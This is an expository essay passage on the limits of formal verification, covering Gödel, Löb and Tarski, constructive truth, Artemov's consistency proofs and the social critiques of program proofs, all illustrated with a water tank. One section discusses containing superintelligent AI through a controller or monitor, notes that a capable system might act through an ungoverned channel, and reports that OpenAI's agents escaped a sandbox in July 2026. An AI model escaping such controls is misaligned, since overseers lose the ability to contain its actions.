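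In Hoare's notation, {true} Q {false} means that Q never ends, because "false" cannot be true afterwards. Suppose Q is the valve program's search, written as a loop that ends only when it finds a contradiction in T. A suitable invariant is "no derivation in T ends in 0 = 1". Running the loop does not affect whether this statement is true, and if it is true, the loop never ends. The proof still has to show that the invariant is true at the start, which amounts to showing that T is consistent. That is a claim of pure arithmetic that no longer mentions the program, and T cannot prove it.

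Every safe program has the invariant "some run can reach the current state". It holds at the start, and every step preserves it. But to show that it excludes the bad event, we must show that no run reaches the bad event, which was the original question. The invariants engineers use are valuable because they are simpler than this one.

### Finite machines

Real computers have finite memory, so the theorems about Turing machines do not strictly apply to them. A machine with n bits of memory can reach at most 2^n states. If it also has finitely many possible inputs at each step, someone could in principle check every state it can reach, as with the tank's 101 levels. Every safe finite machine therefore has a derivation of its safety, even in a weak theory.

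The derivation may be far too long to write down. Melo and colleagues suggest that engineers keep the number of possible states to about 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000. But a computer that checks a billion states a second would still need about 38 million years to check 2^80 of them, so a practical proof still needs an invariant.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that restricting verification to finite systems does not solve its problems. First, checking a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. Second, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure,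 so no procedure can certify safety across all finite configurations in general.

Both results limit general procedures, so they do not rule out a proof that one particular design is safe at every size. For example, suppose a tank holds N litres, where N is at least 5, and its controller adds at most 5 litres when the reading is N − 5 or less, and none otherwise. If the sensor is accurate, the two-case argument for the 100-litre tank works for every such N, so one short proof covers infinitely many finite systems.

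### What a learned proposer changes

Many AI systems for proving and coding combine a learned model that proposes candidates with a program that checks them. Kang and Kim prove that even a model trained on every known exploit or proof cannot settle questions that the checker alone cannot. They call this result Proposer Independence.

For some kinds of problem, a machine can check any proposed answer. A loop can search for an answer by checking candidates from a proposer one at a time, up to a limit that a stopping rule sets for each problem. The loop answers "yes" as soon as a candidate passes the check and "no" if all of them fail. Every "yes" is correct. But if no procedure decides which problems have an answer, the loop wrongly answers "no" to infinitely many that do.

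The loop wrongly returns "no" for infinitely many problems. If there were only finitely many, we could put them in a table and check it before running the loop. The corrected loop would then decide which problems have an answer, contrary to the assumption. This holds for any proposer and stopping rule that a machine can compute.

If the problem is a program and the candidates are inputs that might break it, the result implies that any such loop returns "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If the problem is a sentence and the candidates are derivations, the loop returns "no proof found" for infinitely many theorems. A search for an exploit or for a proof of safety is conclusive only if it succeeds. An exploit shows that one run is unsafe, while a proof, though finite, shows that every run is safe.

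The theorem does not establish how common or important the failures are. A good proposer fails on infinitely many programs, but they might all be ones that nobody would ever write. Kang and Kim accept that a better proposer finds more answers within a given budget, so an engineer could get a proof this year that a worse proposer would never have found for them. With no stopping rule and a proposer that eventually offers every candidate, the loop finds every proof that exists.

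Kang and Kim use the result to support a strict notion of *assurance*, in which a statement is assured in a formal system when a derivation of it in that system is available. The system has to be consistent, and one has to fix it before choosing the statement, since otherwise one could add the statement as an axiom. Assurance has no degrees. They call a program that passes a million tests a lucky guesser at best. Each of the million results is assured, but the claim that the program is safe is no more assured than it was before the tests.

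The term comes from Kim and Kang's longer paper on learning from data, *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026). They say that a machine learns a true probability only if its estimates converge to that probability (the Truth Condition) and it derives this convergence from axioms, definitions and recorded data (the Assurance Condition). A machine that converges by luck meets only the first condition. They don't accept the usual assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution as a premise, because they think it presupposes the structure that the machine is supposed to learn. They also require the machine to be certain that its estimates converge, and prove that a machine which gives its own convergence a probability below 1 tolerates the possibility of error infinitely often.

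This is a reasonable definition of proving a claim about every case, but it is a poor guide to choosing between unproved pumps. Under it, neither a pump that has passed one test nor a pump that has passed a million varied tests has any assurance of safety. The argument for certainty is also much weaker when the future is finite. A pump that runs for ten years and is then scrapped cannot fail infinitely often, and its owner may sensibly accept a small chance that it fails once. Even if the pump has a proof, her confidence in the real tank is a matter of degree, because it depends on how well the model fits the tank.

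### Does complexity put compliance beyond proof?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that a verifier must also fail on individual cases once they contain enough information. Hasan measures information by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity close to a million bits.

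Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string x, made up of the input, the output and the policy that the output should satisfy. The string *complies* if the output satisfies the policy on that input. The main theorem is that for any sound theory T whose proofs a machine can list, T proves no statement of the form "x complies and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. The proof goes like this:

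1. Suppose that T proves such statements for arbitrarily large n.
2. For each such n, write a program that goes through the proofs in T until it finds one of "x complies and K(x) > n" for some x, and then outputs that x.
3. The program consists of a fixed part that describes T and the search, plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down.
4. K(x) is therefore at most a constant plus a small multiple of log n. But T is sound, so K(x) > n. For large n both cannot be true.

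The theorem is correct, but its proof does not depend on compliance. Every step still works if we replace "x complies" with "x = x". Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a theory cannot prove "K(x) > n" for large n.

The corollary does not follow from the theorem. According to the corollary, no such theory can certify all compliant cases whose complexity exceeds any fixed bound. Hasan defines certifying x as proving that x complies, but the theorem is about proving both that x complies and that x is complex. T may be able to prove that x complies without proving that x is complex.

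For example, let x be a million irregular readings from a tank, and let the policy be that no reading exceeds 100. The complexity of x may be very high, but a machine can check compliance by comparing each reading with 100. If x complies, this finite computation gives a proof that it does. T may be unable to prove that no short program outputs the same readings, but preventing a spill does not require knowing that. In general, if a machine can check compliance, every compliant x has a proof of compliance, however complex x is.

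The two parts of Hasan's statement also differ in logical form. "K(x) > n" is a universal statement, because it means that no program of length n or less outputs x, however long it runs. A single mechanical check can determine whether one recorded interaction complied.

Some policies cannot be checked mechanically. If the output is itself a program, and the policy says that this program must never open a valve, then some compliant outputs have no proof of compliance in T. This is another consequence of Gödel's theorem, and it does not require the output to be complex. For example, a short program can search T for a contradiction and open the valve only if it finds one. If T is consistent, the program never opens the valve, but T cannot prove this.

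Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This may be good engineering, but the corollary would not support it even if the corollary were true, because nobody can attach a proof that x complies if no such proof exists in T.

### Containment and safety by construction

Alfonseca and colleagues applied undecidability to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. They asked whether a control strategy could run a program R on an input D if and only if this harms no human. Their proof, published in 2021, is the reduction from halting with "harm humans" in place of an overflow. The program HaltHarm runs a given Turing machine in isolation and harms humans if the machine halts. A procedure that detected harm in every case would therefore decide halting. They assume that a superintelligent program can simulate every Turing machine, and conclude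 that containing it is impossible in principle.

Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion is right under their definition of containment, which requires a strategy to allow *every* harmless run. Their theorem does not rule out a strategy that stops all harmful runs and some harmless ones too, such as switching the machine off. They consider complete isolation, but object that it would lose the machine's benefits.

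One less drastic strategy is to connect a computer that can run any program to the tank's pump, but pass all its requests through the tank's controller, which cuts them down to what the rule allows. Nobody can decide in general what the program will request, but in the model the tank never overflows, whatever the request. This can be proved without any assumptions about the program. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification on the grounds that its techniques work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as input. In this example, the program and its inputs are unrestricted, and the controller restricts only what reaches the pump.

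Containing a superintelligence would be far harder than protecting a tank, mostly for reasons unrelated to computability. Alfonseca and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that people could write perfectly reliable control strategies in a precise language, but nobody has done that for "harm". A capable system might also act through a channel the controller does not govern. Kang and Kim note that using a monitor replaces the claim that a program is safe with the claim that every path out goes through the monitor. The second claim was false of the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

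Melo and colleagues respond to the undecidability results by recommending that engineers build systems that are safe by construction. Engineers would start with a finite set of components that provably have some property and operations that provably preserve it. Any system they build from these in finitely many steps then has the property, so infinitely many systems can be proved to have it. In one design, a "judge" function inspects each output of a model and replaces any it rejects with a fixed output that it accepts. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

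Most of the work is proving that the operations preserve the property. For example, two controllers that each add at most 5 litres when the reading is 95 or less are safe on their own. But if both control pumps on the same tank and both read 95, they can add 10 litres and raise the level to 105. A judge that checks only single outputs can fail in a similar way. It might approve 5 litres at each of twenty-one steps, which would overflow a tank that started empty.

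Melo and colleagues also require every system to halt within a bounded number of steps. A feed-forward neural network (one without loops) always halts because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has L bits, one could check all 2^L inputs. But a program that runs the network repeatedly in a loop, as AI agents do with language models, may never halt, so the judge may never receive a final output. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a step counter or another mechanism that forces the system into a final state.

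They say that once halting is decidable, other properties are decidable too. This is correct for inputs of a fixed length, as in their neural-network example, but it can fail when there are infinitely many possible inputs. For example, a program could take any number, check whether it codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in T, and open the valve if it does. This program halts on every input, but it is safe only if T is consistent. They also concede that halting only makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned, and does not make the system aligned.

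Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about a system today may not apply once the system has modified itself. His theorem concerns a fixed rule that turns each program into a successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some further conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves safety. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

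This repeats the misreading of undecidability. In a sequence of tank controllers, each could replace itself with one that waits a step longer between additions of water. Every controller behaves differently from the one before, but all of them add at most 5 litres when the reading is 95 or less and no water when it is higher, so one invariant proves the whole sequence safe. The replacement rule might turn some other safe controller into an unsafe one, in which case his theorem applies to the rule. But the proof still holds if that other controller never appears in the sequence.

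## Accounts on which truth is a kind of proof

Constructive mathematicians hold that only a proof makes a mathematical statement true. They therefore reject the assumption that a program can be safe whether or not anyone can prove it, which is the assumption behind saying that a theory fails to prove some safe programs safe. L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded this school, came close to this view of truth in writings from 1907, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic*.

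### What counts as a proof

Arend Heyting and Andrei Kolmogorov explained each logical word by stating what a proof of a sentence containing it consists of. Logicians call the result the Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov interpretation. Paul Taylor's textbook *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* and the encyclopedia article *Intuitionism and Intuitionistic Logic* give clauses along these lines:

- A proof of "A and B" is a pair, made up of a proof of A and a proof of B.
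- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, with a label that tells which.
- A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "not A" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of 0 = 1.
- A proof of "every x has F" is a function that takes any object d and returns a proof that d has F.
- A proof of "some x has F" is a pair, made up of an object d and a proof that d has F.

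For the 100-litre tank, measured in whole litres, a proof of "every level is at most 95 or above 95" is a function that compares a level with 95. Given 97, it returns the label "above" and the calculation that 97 > 95. The tank's safety proof starts with this function to determine which of its two cases applies. For the tank whose sensor reads 4 litres low, a proof of "some run overflows" is a run that starts at 4 litres and adds 5 litres twenty times, together with the calculation 4 + 20 × 5 = 104.

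The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* points out that in classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, "A or B" means only that A and B are not both false. The earlier program opens a valve if it finds a contradiction in a theory T. Classical logic lets us assert, without further proof, that the valve either stays shut forever or opens at some step. A constructive proof would have to show which, and nobody has such a proof if T is ZFC. Constructivists therefore don't assert the sentence, though they don't call it false either.

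### Dummett's and Prawitz's arguments from meaning

Brouwer thought of mathematics as a mental activity. In the 1970s, the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett argued for much the same logic without that premise, basing his argument on what it takes to understand a sentence.

1. A speaker who understands a sentence must be able to show this in the way she uses it. Otherwise nobody could teach the sentence or tell whether she had learned it.
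2. Suppose that the meaning of "the valve never opens" is a condition that can hold even if nobody could ever recognise that it holds.
3. Nothing the speaker does could then show that she knows what this condition is.
4. The meaning must therefore lie in something she can recognise, and for a mathematical sentence that is a proof.

The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz started from the proof system that Gerhard Gentzen devised in the 1930s, in which some rules let us derive a sentence containing a given logical word and others let us draw inferences from it. Prawitz held that the first kind of rule fixes the word's meaning, so the second kind needs a justification. Inferring A from "A and B" is easy to justify, because anyone who reached "A and B" by the rule for "and" already had a proof of A. Excluded middle, the law that "A or not A" holds for every A, has no such justification, because it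 lets us assert the sentence when we have proved neither half.

The weakest step in Dummett's argument is the third. A classical mathematician can reply that the speaker does show what she means by "never" by checking particular steps, inferring that the valve is shut at step 1,000, and taking the claim back if it opens. She learned the word "every" on collections she could go through one by one and now applies it to a longer one. Dummett did not accept this reply, because it seems to credit her with an idea of how things would look to a being that could survey infinitely many steps. Philosophers still disagree about who is right, but the outcome makes little difference to proofs of safety, as the discussion of proof checkers will show.

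### Propositions and judgements

Per Martin-Löf, another Swedish logician, avoided the conclusion that if truth is proof, an unproved statement must be untrue. In a 1985 talk, published as *Truth of a Proposition, Evidence of a Judgment* (1987), he treated a proposition, its truth, and the judgement that it is true as separate notions. *Type theory and its meaning explanations* (2015) writes the two basic judgements as "P prop" (P is a proposition) and "P true".

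In *Truth of Empirical Propositions*, Martin-Löf (2014) says that we define a proposition by specifying how to form its *canonical* proofs, the ones in standard form. To be entitled to judge the proposition true, we need a proof, but not necessarily a canonical one. It can be a program that would produce a canonical proof if we ran it, much as computing 2³ gives the numeral 8.

An engineer who wonders whether a valve ever opens already has a proposition, because she knows what would count as a proof of it. She is not yet entitled to judge it true, which would take a proof, or false, which would take a proof of its negation.

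### Rocq and Lean

The clauses for "and", "or" and "if" closely resemble pairs, labelled alternatives and functions in programming. Type theory takes the resemblance literally by treating a proposition as the type of its proofs, so proving it means writing a program of that type. This idea, known as *propositions as types*, turns proof checking into type checking. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean both work this way. In them, the tank's safety theorem is the type of functions that take a run and evidence that it obeys the tank equations, and return evidence that the level stays at or below 100. Zach notes that many of the proof systems mathematicians now use are built on versions of intuitionistic type theory.

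People can use these systems without believing that truth is proof. Most mathematics in Lean is classical, though it is written in a notation that constructivists invented. Rocq on its own is constructive, but a user can add excluded middle as an axiom. Lean comes with three standard axioms that together imply excluded middle. One makes equivalent propositions equal, one governs the grouping of objects into classes, and the third, the axiom of choice, supplies an element of any type that has one. "The valve stays shut or it opens" is therefore a one-line theorem in Lean, but running its proof doesn't show which of the two is true, because the axiom of choice includes no program for computing the element it supplies.

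A constructivist who accepts that Lean's theory is consistent can accept a safety claim proved in Lean, even if she rejects the proof. A consistent theory never proves an unsafe program safe, and the argument for this applies excluded middle only to the result of a mechanical check, which constructivists allow. For proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), she need not even assume consistency, because Gödel showed in 1933 that every universal statement PA proves also has a proof in Heyting arithmetic, which has the same axioms but uses constructive logic.

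### Provable in what, and by whom

"True when it has a proof" can mean at least three things: that the statement is provable in one fixed theory T, that it is provable by some correct means, or that somebody has actually proved it.

Provability in T fails as an account of truth because of the incompleteness theorems. Suppose someone holds that "true" just means "provable in T". She presumably believes that T does not prove 0 = 1. But if she is right, T cannot prove that belief, so by her definition it is not true. The valve program raises a similar problem. For each number of steps, T proves that the valve is shut after that many steps, but T does not prove the general claim that it is shut after every number of steps. On her account each particular claim is true and the general claim is not, which conflicts with the meaning of "every". Provability in a consistent theory does not guarantee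 truth either, because a consistent theory with a false axiom, such as PA + ¬Con(PA), proves some falsehoods.

Few constructivists ever equated truth with provability in a particular formal system. Brouwer thought that no formal system captures mathematical proof, so a theorem about the limits of each formal system did not undermine his view. When a constructivist learns that a system T does not prove a valve safe, she looks for a proof by other means. Prawitz takes a statement to be true if a proof of it exists in a tenseless sense, so that a proof can exist before anyone finds it. On this account, a statement does not become true when someone finds a proof. But the account brings back something like the facts beyond our reach that Dummett wanted to avoid, because if a proof exists that no one will ever find, nothing in our use of the sentence reveals it.

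Brouwer was stricter and recognised only truths that someone had experienced. On his account, a theorem becomes true when someone proves it. This sounds odd to most mathematicians, who think of a proof as the discovery of something already true.

The constructivist must also restrict which means of proof count as correct. Otherwise, anyone could derive "the valve never opens" by adopting it as an axiom. The starting points have to be evident, and people disagree about which ones are.

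### Tarski's undefinability theorem

Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem states that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. So no theory whose proofs a machine can check has exactly the truths of arithmetic as its theorems.

1. Suppose that a formula True(x) did so.
2. The method that produced the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem also produces a sentence λ that is equivalent to "the code of λ does not satisfy True".
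3. If λ is true, its code satisfies True, so λ is false. If λ is false, its code does not satisfy True, so λ is true.

Provability in T, by contrast, has such a formula, namely "some number codes a derivation in T of the sentence with code x". So provability in T cannot be the same as truth, whatever T is. If T is sound, all its theorems are true, so there must be truths that T does not prove.

Tarski's theorem applies to constructivist accounts of truth too. If A is always equivalent to "A is provable by some means", then no arithmetical formula can express provability in this broad sense, because λ would again contradict itself if one did.

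The theorem does allow truth predicates for part of the language. For every n, arithmetic can define truth for sentences in which "every" and "some" alternate at most n times. Truth for safety statements is definable in this way. Provability in T does not match it, because a consistent T cannot prove some safe programs safe. These partial truth predicates are the main tool in a recent argument that Gödel's second theorem has been misread for ninety years.

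### Artemov's proof of consistency

The logician Sergei Artemov claims that PA can prove its own consistency. He accepts that PA does not prove the sentence Con(PA), but he thinks consistency is a scheme, an infinite series of claims: 0 does not code a derivation of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on.

Proving each member of the series is easy, given that PA is consistent, because a machine can check each number. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, also asks for a *selector proof*, which consists of a computable function that returns a PA-proof of the nth claim for each n, and a proof in PA that the function always succeeds. He points out that this resembles the constructive clause for "every" with Georg Kreisel's added requirement that a proof of "every x has F" include a proof that its function works. He also argues that mathematicians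 use selector proofs all the time. For instance, to show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, we compute the coefficients for any given pair and prove the equation for that pair.

For consistency, the function takes a derivation D and finds a number n large enough to cover the complexity of every formula in D. It then builds the truth predicate for formulas of complexity up to n and shows that the axioms in D satisfy it and that the rules preserve it. Since 0 = 1 does not satisfy the predicate, 0 = 1 is not in D. The predicate plays the same part as the invariant in the tank's proof. Artemov observes that Gödel's theorem rules out a single invariant for all derivations, but not a different one for each.

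The argument for preferring the scheme to the sentence Con(PA) starts from the fact that PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, but also of structures that contain further, "non-standard" elements. In some of these structures Con(PA) is false, because a non-standard element satisfies the formula for "codes a derivation of 0 = 1" although it corresponds to no finite list of sentences. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency, so its unprovability does not settle whether PA can prove its own consistency.

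This argument seems to prove too much, because the problem of non-standard elements arises for every universal sentence, including "the tank never overflows", and engineers have not asked for a scheme of instances there. When we read Con(PA) as a statement about ordinary numbers, it means exactly that PA has no derivation of a contradiction. We can extend the notion of proof to cover schemes, but then "PA proves its consistency" no longer means what Gödel's theorem rules out.

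The philosopher Riki Heck raised a more damaging objection to the value of selector proofs in 2019. Heck pointed out that a weak part of PA can prove that even the theory PA + (0 = 1) proves every claim in its own consistency scheme, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. Artemov replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that this was a misunderstanding, because he had considered that notion of consistency and rejected it. Heck answered that Artemov's own proof was an informal version of the same thing.

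A theorem in Gadsby (2025), *Properties of Selector Proofs*, supports Heck's worry. For any property F that a machine can check, T has a selector proof of F exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then every x has F". For T's own consistency, this condition becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which T proves trivially. As in Weaver's example, if x codes a contradiction, the selector can use that contradiction to derive that x doesn't. Gadsby takes no side on Artemov's philosophical claim. The theorem also explains why PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently.

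Artemov agrees that the trick is no proof of consistency. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he requires the selector to come from a genuine informal argument and admits that formal syntax cannot be used to distinguish a genuine argument from a sham. He replies that Gödel's readers also need informal judgement, to reject artificial consistency sentences that PA can prove. They do, but only to judge what a formula means. Artemov's informal argument has to supply the whole reason for believing that PA is consistent, yet it relies on PA's own axioms, and anyone who trusts those axioms already has that reason.

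Even after PA has proved a universal statement, verification still needs the separate assumption that PA is consistent, contrary to Artemov's (2024) suggestion. The selector gives us a PA-proof that a given derivation is harmless, but we have to trust PA-proofs to conclude that it *is* harmless. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner 2026) extends selector proofs to set theory and states that they give no general passage from provability to truth. They therefore don't help a tank that installs any controller with a proof of safety. For each particular derivation, T does prove that if it is a derivation of Safe(C), then C is safe, a fact that Gadsby credits to Gödel. But the tank's makers need the general rule, which Löb's theorem still prevents T from proving.

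### The valve that stays shut

Suppose that T is consistent, so the valve program never opens its valve and T cannot prove this. Is the program safe?

If truth is truth in the model, "the program is safe" is true whether or not T proves it. If truth is provability in T, the claim is not true, even though the valve stays shut. On Artemov's account, T does establish safety, one step at a time, because the claims that the valve is shut after n steps amount to the consistency scheme. But if the program searches T + Con(T) instead, T cannot establish safety even in this way, by Gadsby's theorem, assuming T does not prove its own inconsistency.

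If truth is provability by some means, whether the valve is safe depends on T. Gentzen gave a consistency proof for PA in 1936. As Zach describes it, the proof transforms derivations into a simple form and uses a principle of induction stronger than PA's to show that the transformation always ends. Many constructivists accept that principle, so they can judge the PA version of the valve safe. Nobody has a comparable proof for ZFC, so they would withhold judgement on that version. If truth also requires that someone has found the proof, the PA version became safe around 1936, even though a copy built in 1935 would also have kept its valve shut.

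A classical mathematician can allow that there might be a controller that never fails but whose safety cannot be proved by any means. A constructivist cannot allow this, because showing that a statement has no possible proof means showing how any proof of it would lead to a contradiction, and that proves its negation. In practice they will never have to argue over an example, because anyone who demonstrated that a particular controller never fails would have proved it safe.

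### Geese on the Capitol

In a 2014 lecture, Martin-Löf considers propositions about the real world rather than about programs and numbers. He starts with Dummett's example that either an odd or an even number of geese cackled on the Capitol when the Gauls attacked Rome in 390 BC. The sentence is plainly true, but nobody recorded the number, so we can't prove either half. The constructive clause for "or" requires a proof of one half, so by that clause we should have no right to assert the sentence. Martin-Löf concludes that the account of truth that works for mathematics fails here. An engineer has the same problem with "the tank overflowed last night or it did not" if the floor has dried and the log is missing.

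He fixes this by distinguishing quantities we calculate from quantities we determine by experiment, where "experiment" is broad enough to include counting geese. An empirical proposition applies a mathematical condition to quantities of the second kind, and it is true if the condition holds of their values. For the geese, the value is the number we *would* have got if we had been there to count. So the truth of the sentence about last night's tank depends on what somebody with a measuring stick would have found, not on any proof we possess.

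Defining truth by the result of an experiment suits claims about single past events better than safety claims. "The tank never overflows" is about the level at every future moment, which no experiment today can measure. The definition also requires choosing an experiment. If the level were by definition whatever the sensor reads, a sensor that reads 4 litres low would count as accurate, and there would be no explanation for water spilling while the reading was below the tank's capacity.

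Constructive clauses differ on what counts as a proof of a sentence without logical words, such as "the level is 97". The clause in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires a mathematical construction, while Taylor's version requires going out into the world and looking. On either version, the tank's safety theorem is a function that takes a proof that the reading equals the level at every step and returns a proof that the tank does not overflow. For the steel tank with the bad sensor, the first proof does not exist, so the function cannot be applied.

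## The dispute over whether programs can be verified at all

Constructivists and classical mathematicians disagree about what makes a statement true, but both regard a proof as an excellent reason to believe it. In the late 1970s and 1980s, several critics denied that proofs about programs provide such a reason. Some said that nobody reads these proofs, and others said that the proofs are about models or abstractions, not the machines people depend on. Donald MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) includes a history of the dispute.

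### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) starts from how mathematicians work. A mathematician who thinks she has a proof explains it to colleagues at a blackboard. If they believe it, she writes it up, and referees and readers look for mistakes. People who accept the theorem restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. Each new version makes it less likely that the original was a mistake. Gauss, for example, found at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 mathematicians knew more than fifty.

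A written proof alone gives much less assurance that a theorem is true. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. In the 1970s, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about a homotopy group, an algebraic object that topologists use to study shapes. They exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. A third group then got the American answer by another route, and the Japanese group reconsidered its result.

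De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof. They thought such proofs were long but shallow, so nobody would explain one at a blackboard or borrow an idea from it, the way mathematicians do with theirs. People would have to either believe the proof blindly or not believe it.

They had other objections too, which do not depend on how mathematicians behave:

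- A requirement starts out informal and a program is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step between them.
- When a program fails, programmers change it in the light of the specification, or change the specification in the light of the program. After enough of this the two are no longer independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence.
- Large systems are not just small algorithms put together. The payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates, and changing one line of a program may mean proving it again from scratch.
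- People who believe that a program cannot fail leave out safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, made no special provision for handling errors at run time, because they expected programmers to verify every Euclid program.

The last objection applies to the water tank. An engineer who trusts her proof might leave out the overflow pipe, and then a sensor that reads 4 litres low would cause water to spill onto the floor. De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as engineers do, and pointed out that engineers never use "reliable" to mean "perfect".

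### What a proof checker changes

De Millo and colleagues described how mathematicians become confident in a theorem, and did not claim that accepting a theorem makes it true. They said that mathematicians who accept a theorem think somebody could derive it formally, though for almost all theorems nobody ever will. By their account, a "verified" result is one that competent people have examined, used and come to believe. Such people can be wrong, as believers in Kempe's proof were for eleven years.

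Proof checkers undermine the claim that a proof nobody reads is worthless. De Millo and colleagues considered a program that *finds* proofs, and thought any faith in it would be blind. But checking a derivation is much easier than finding one, and a small kernel can do it. HOL Light's kernel is short enough for people to read and argue about, and everyone who uses it can notice its errors. People can therefore come to trust the kernel in the way De Millo and colleagues describe, and that trust extends to the 20,000-line derivations it checks, which nobody reads. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) agreed that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable but thought this was little to worry about.

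They also predicted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real program. The verified C compiler and operating-system kernel show that this was wrong. They based their case partly on a result Albert Meyer had presented in a lecture, that a computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits, even in a simple theory, would have to fill the observable universe. But, like the undecidability results, this applies to a machine that must handle *every* formula, so a particular program may still have a short proof.

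*Communications of the ACM*, which had published the paper, printed a group of letters about it as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. One was *Letter to the Editor* by Leslie Lamport, whose safety proofs began this line of work. In a later comment on his letter, he said that the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He mainly objected that it offered a choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect far too much of it, though he admitted that there were quite a few such enthusiasts.

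Mathematicians and users of proof checkers still disagree about what counts as a proof. Ladkin recalls a talk at Berkeley in which Lamport said that mathematicians only think they prove things, and that only people who work on automated theorem proving really do. Lamport's example was an elementary assertion in the introduction to a standard topology textbook. William Kahan, who was in the audience, did not agree at all.

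The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 article, took nearly the opposite view to Lamport's. He called a formal derivation a mathematical *model* of a proof, and observed that people had been proving theorems for thousands of years before logicians built the model. For instance, mathematicians often prove one case and remark that the others follow by symmetry. Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for this, because the symmetry may not show in the form of individual sentences. (A user of a proof checker can often get the same effect by first proving that exchanging the cases preserves the claim.)

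Whether a proof is illuminating matters less for a safety claim, because the people whose safety depends on the claim don't need to understand why it is true. Goguen (2006), in *Theorem Proving and Algebra*, says that users want to know whether certain properties are true of certain models, and put up with proof as a "necessary nuisance".

Someone still has to read the specification, and a proof checker cannot help with that. On the evidence so far, I think the social account is still right about this for large systems. "The level never exceeds 100 litres" is short enough for a plumber to criticise. A specification of the French payroll might be about as long as the program, so it would need the same patient readers that De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would find.

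### The moon over Thule

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. An informal threat-assessment conference judged an attack very unlikely, partly because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York. The radar was picking up reflections from the risen moon.

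Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith saw no reason to think that a proof would have revealed the problem. People who build a computer system first model its surroundings, then write the specification and the program in terms of that model. If the model omits the moon, the specification and the program will omit it too, and a proof can still show that the two agree.

In this story, nothing at Thule was faulty, so a tank with no lid is a closer parallel than the tank with the bad sensor. The open tank's sensor is accurate and its pump follows the rule, but the model leaves out rain, so a wet week can still make the tank overflow.

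Smith distinguished the relation between a program and its model, which logic can study, from the relation between the model and the world, for which he said there was no theory. He thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to call their results proofs of correctness, and suggested the term "relative consistency" instead.

Even with relative consistency, a program may not do what the programmer wanted. Smith gives the example of a program that splits a number C into factors A and B, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. The programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, and the new version returns −1 and −14.

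Smith also tried to specify a refrigerator. A specification might require it to keep its inside between 3 and 6 degrees. A working refrigerator would violate this if a customer unplugged it or ran a toaster inside it. The specification therefore has to assume normal use, and Smith doubted that anyone could list everything normal use includes.

Tests in a simulator have the same problem, because programmers build the simulator from a model too. Smith put more trust in long experience with a system in its real setting. The missile-defence programme known as Star Wars would have needed an estimated ten million lines of code, and nobody could have gained that experience with it without a nuclear war.

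Smith is right that no proof can show that a model fits the world, but people can still have good evidence that it does. An inspector can compare the tank's sensor with a measuring stick at twenty levels, and anyone can see whether the tank has a lid. The proof helps, because the inspector can learn from its premises what to measure. Smith valued attempts at proof for a similar reason. To attempt a proof, people have to spell out the model, and they find many bugs in the process.

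How much this matters in practice depends on what causes accidents. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist whom egdaylight quotes, writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If so, proving that a program meets its requirements addresses only a small part of the danger.

### Fetzer's argument about running machines

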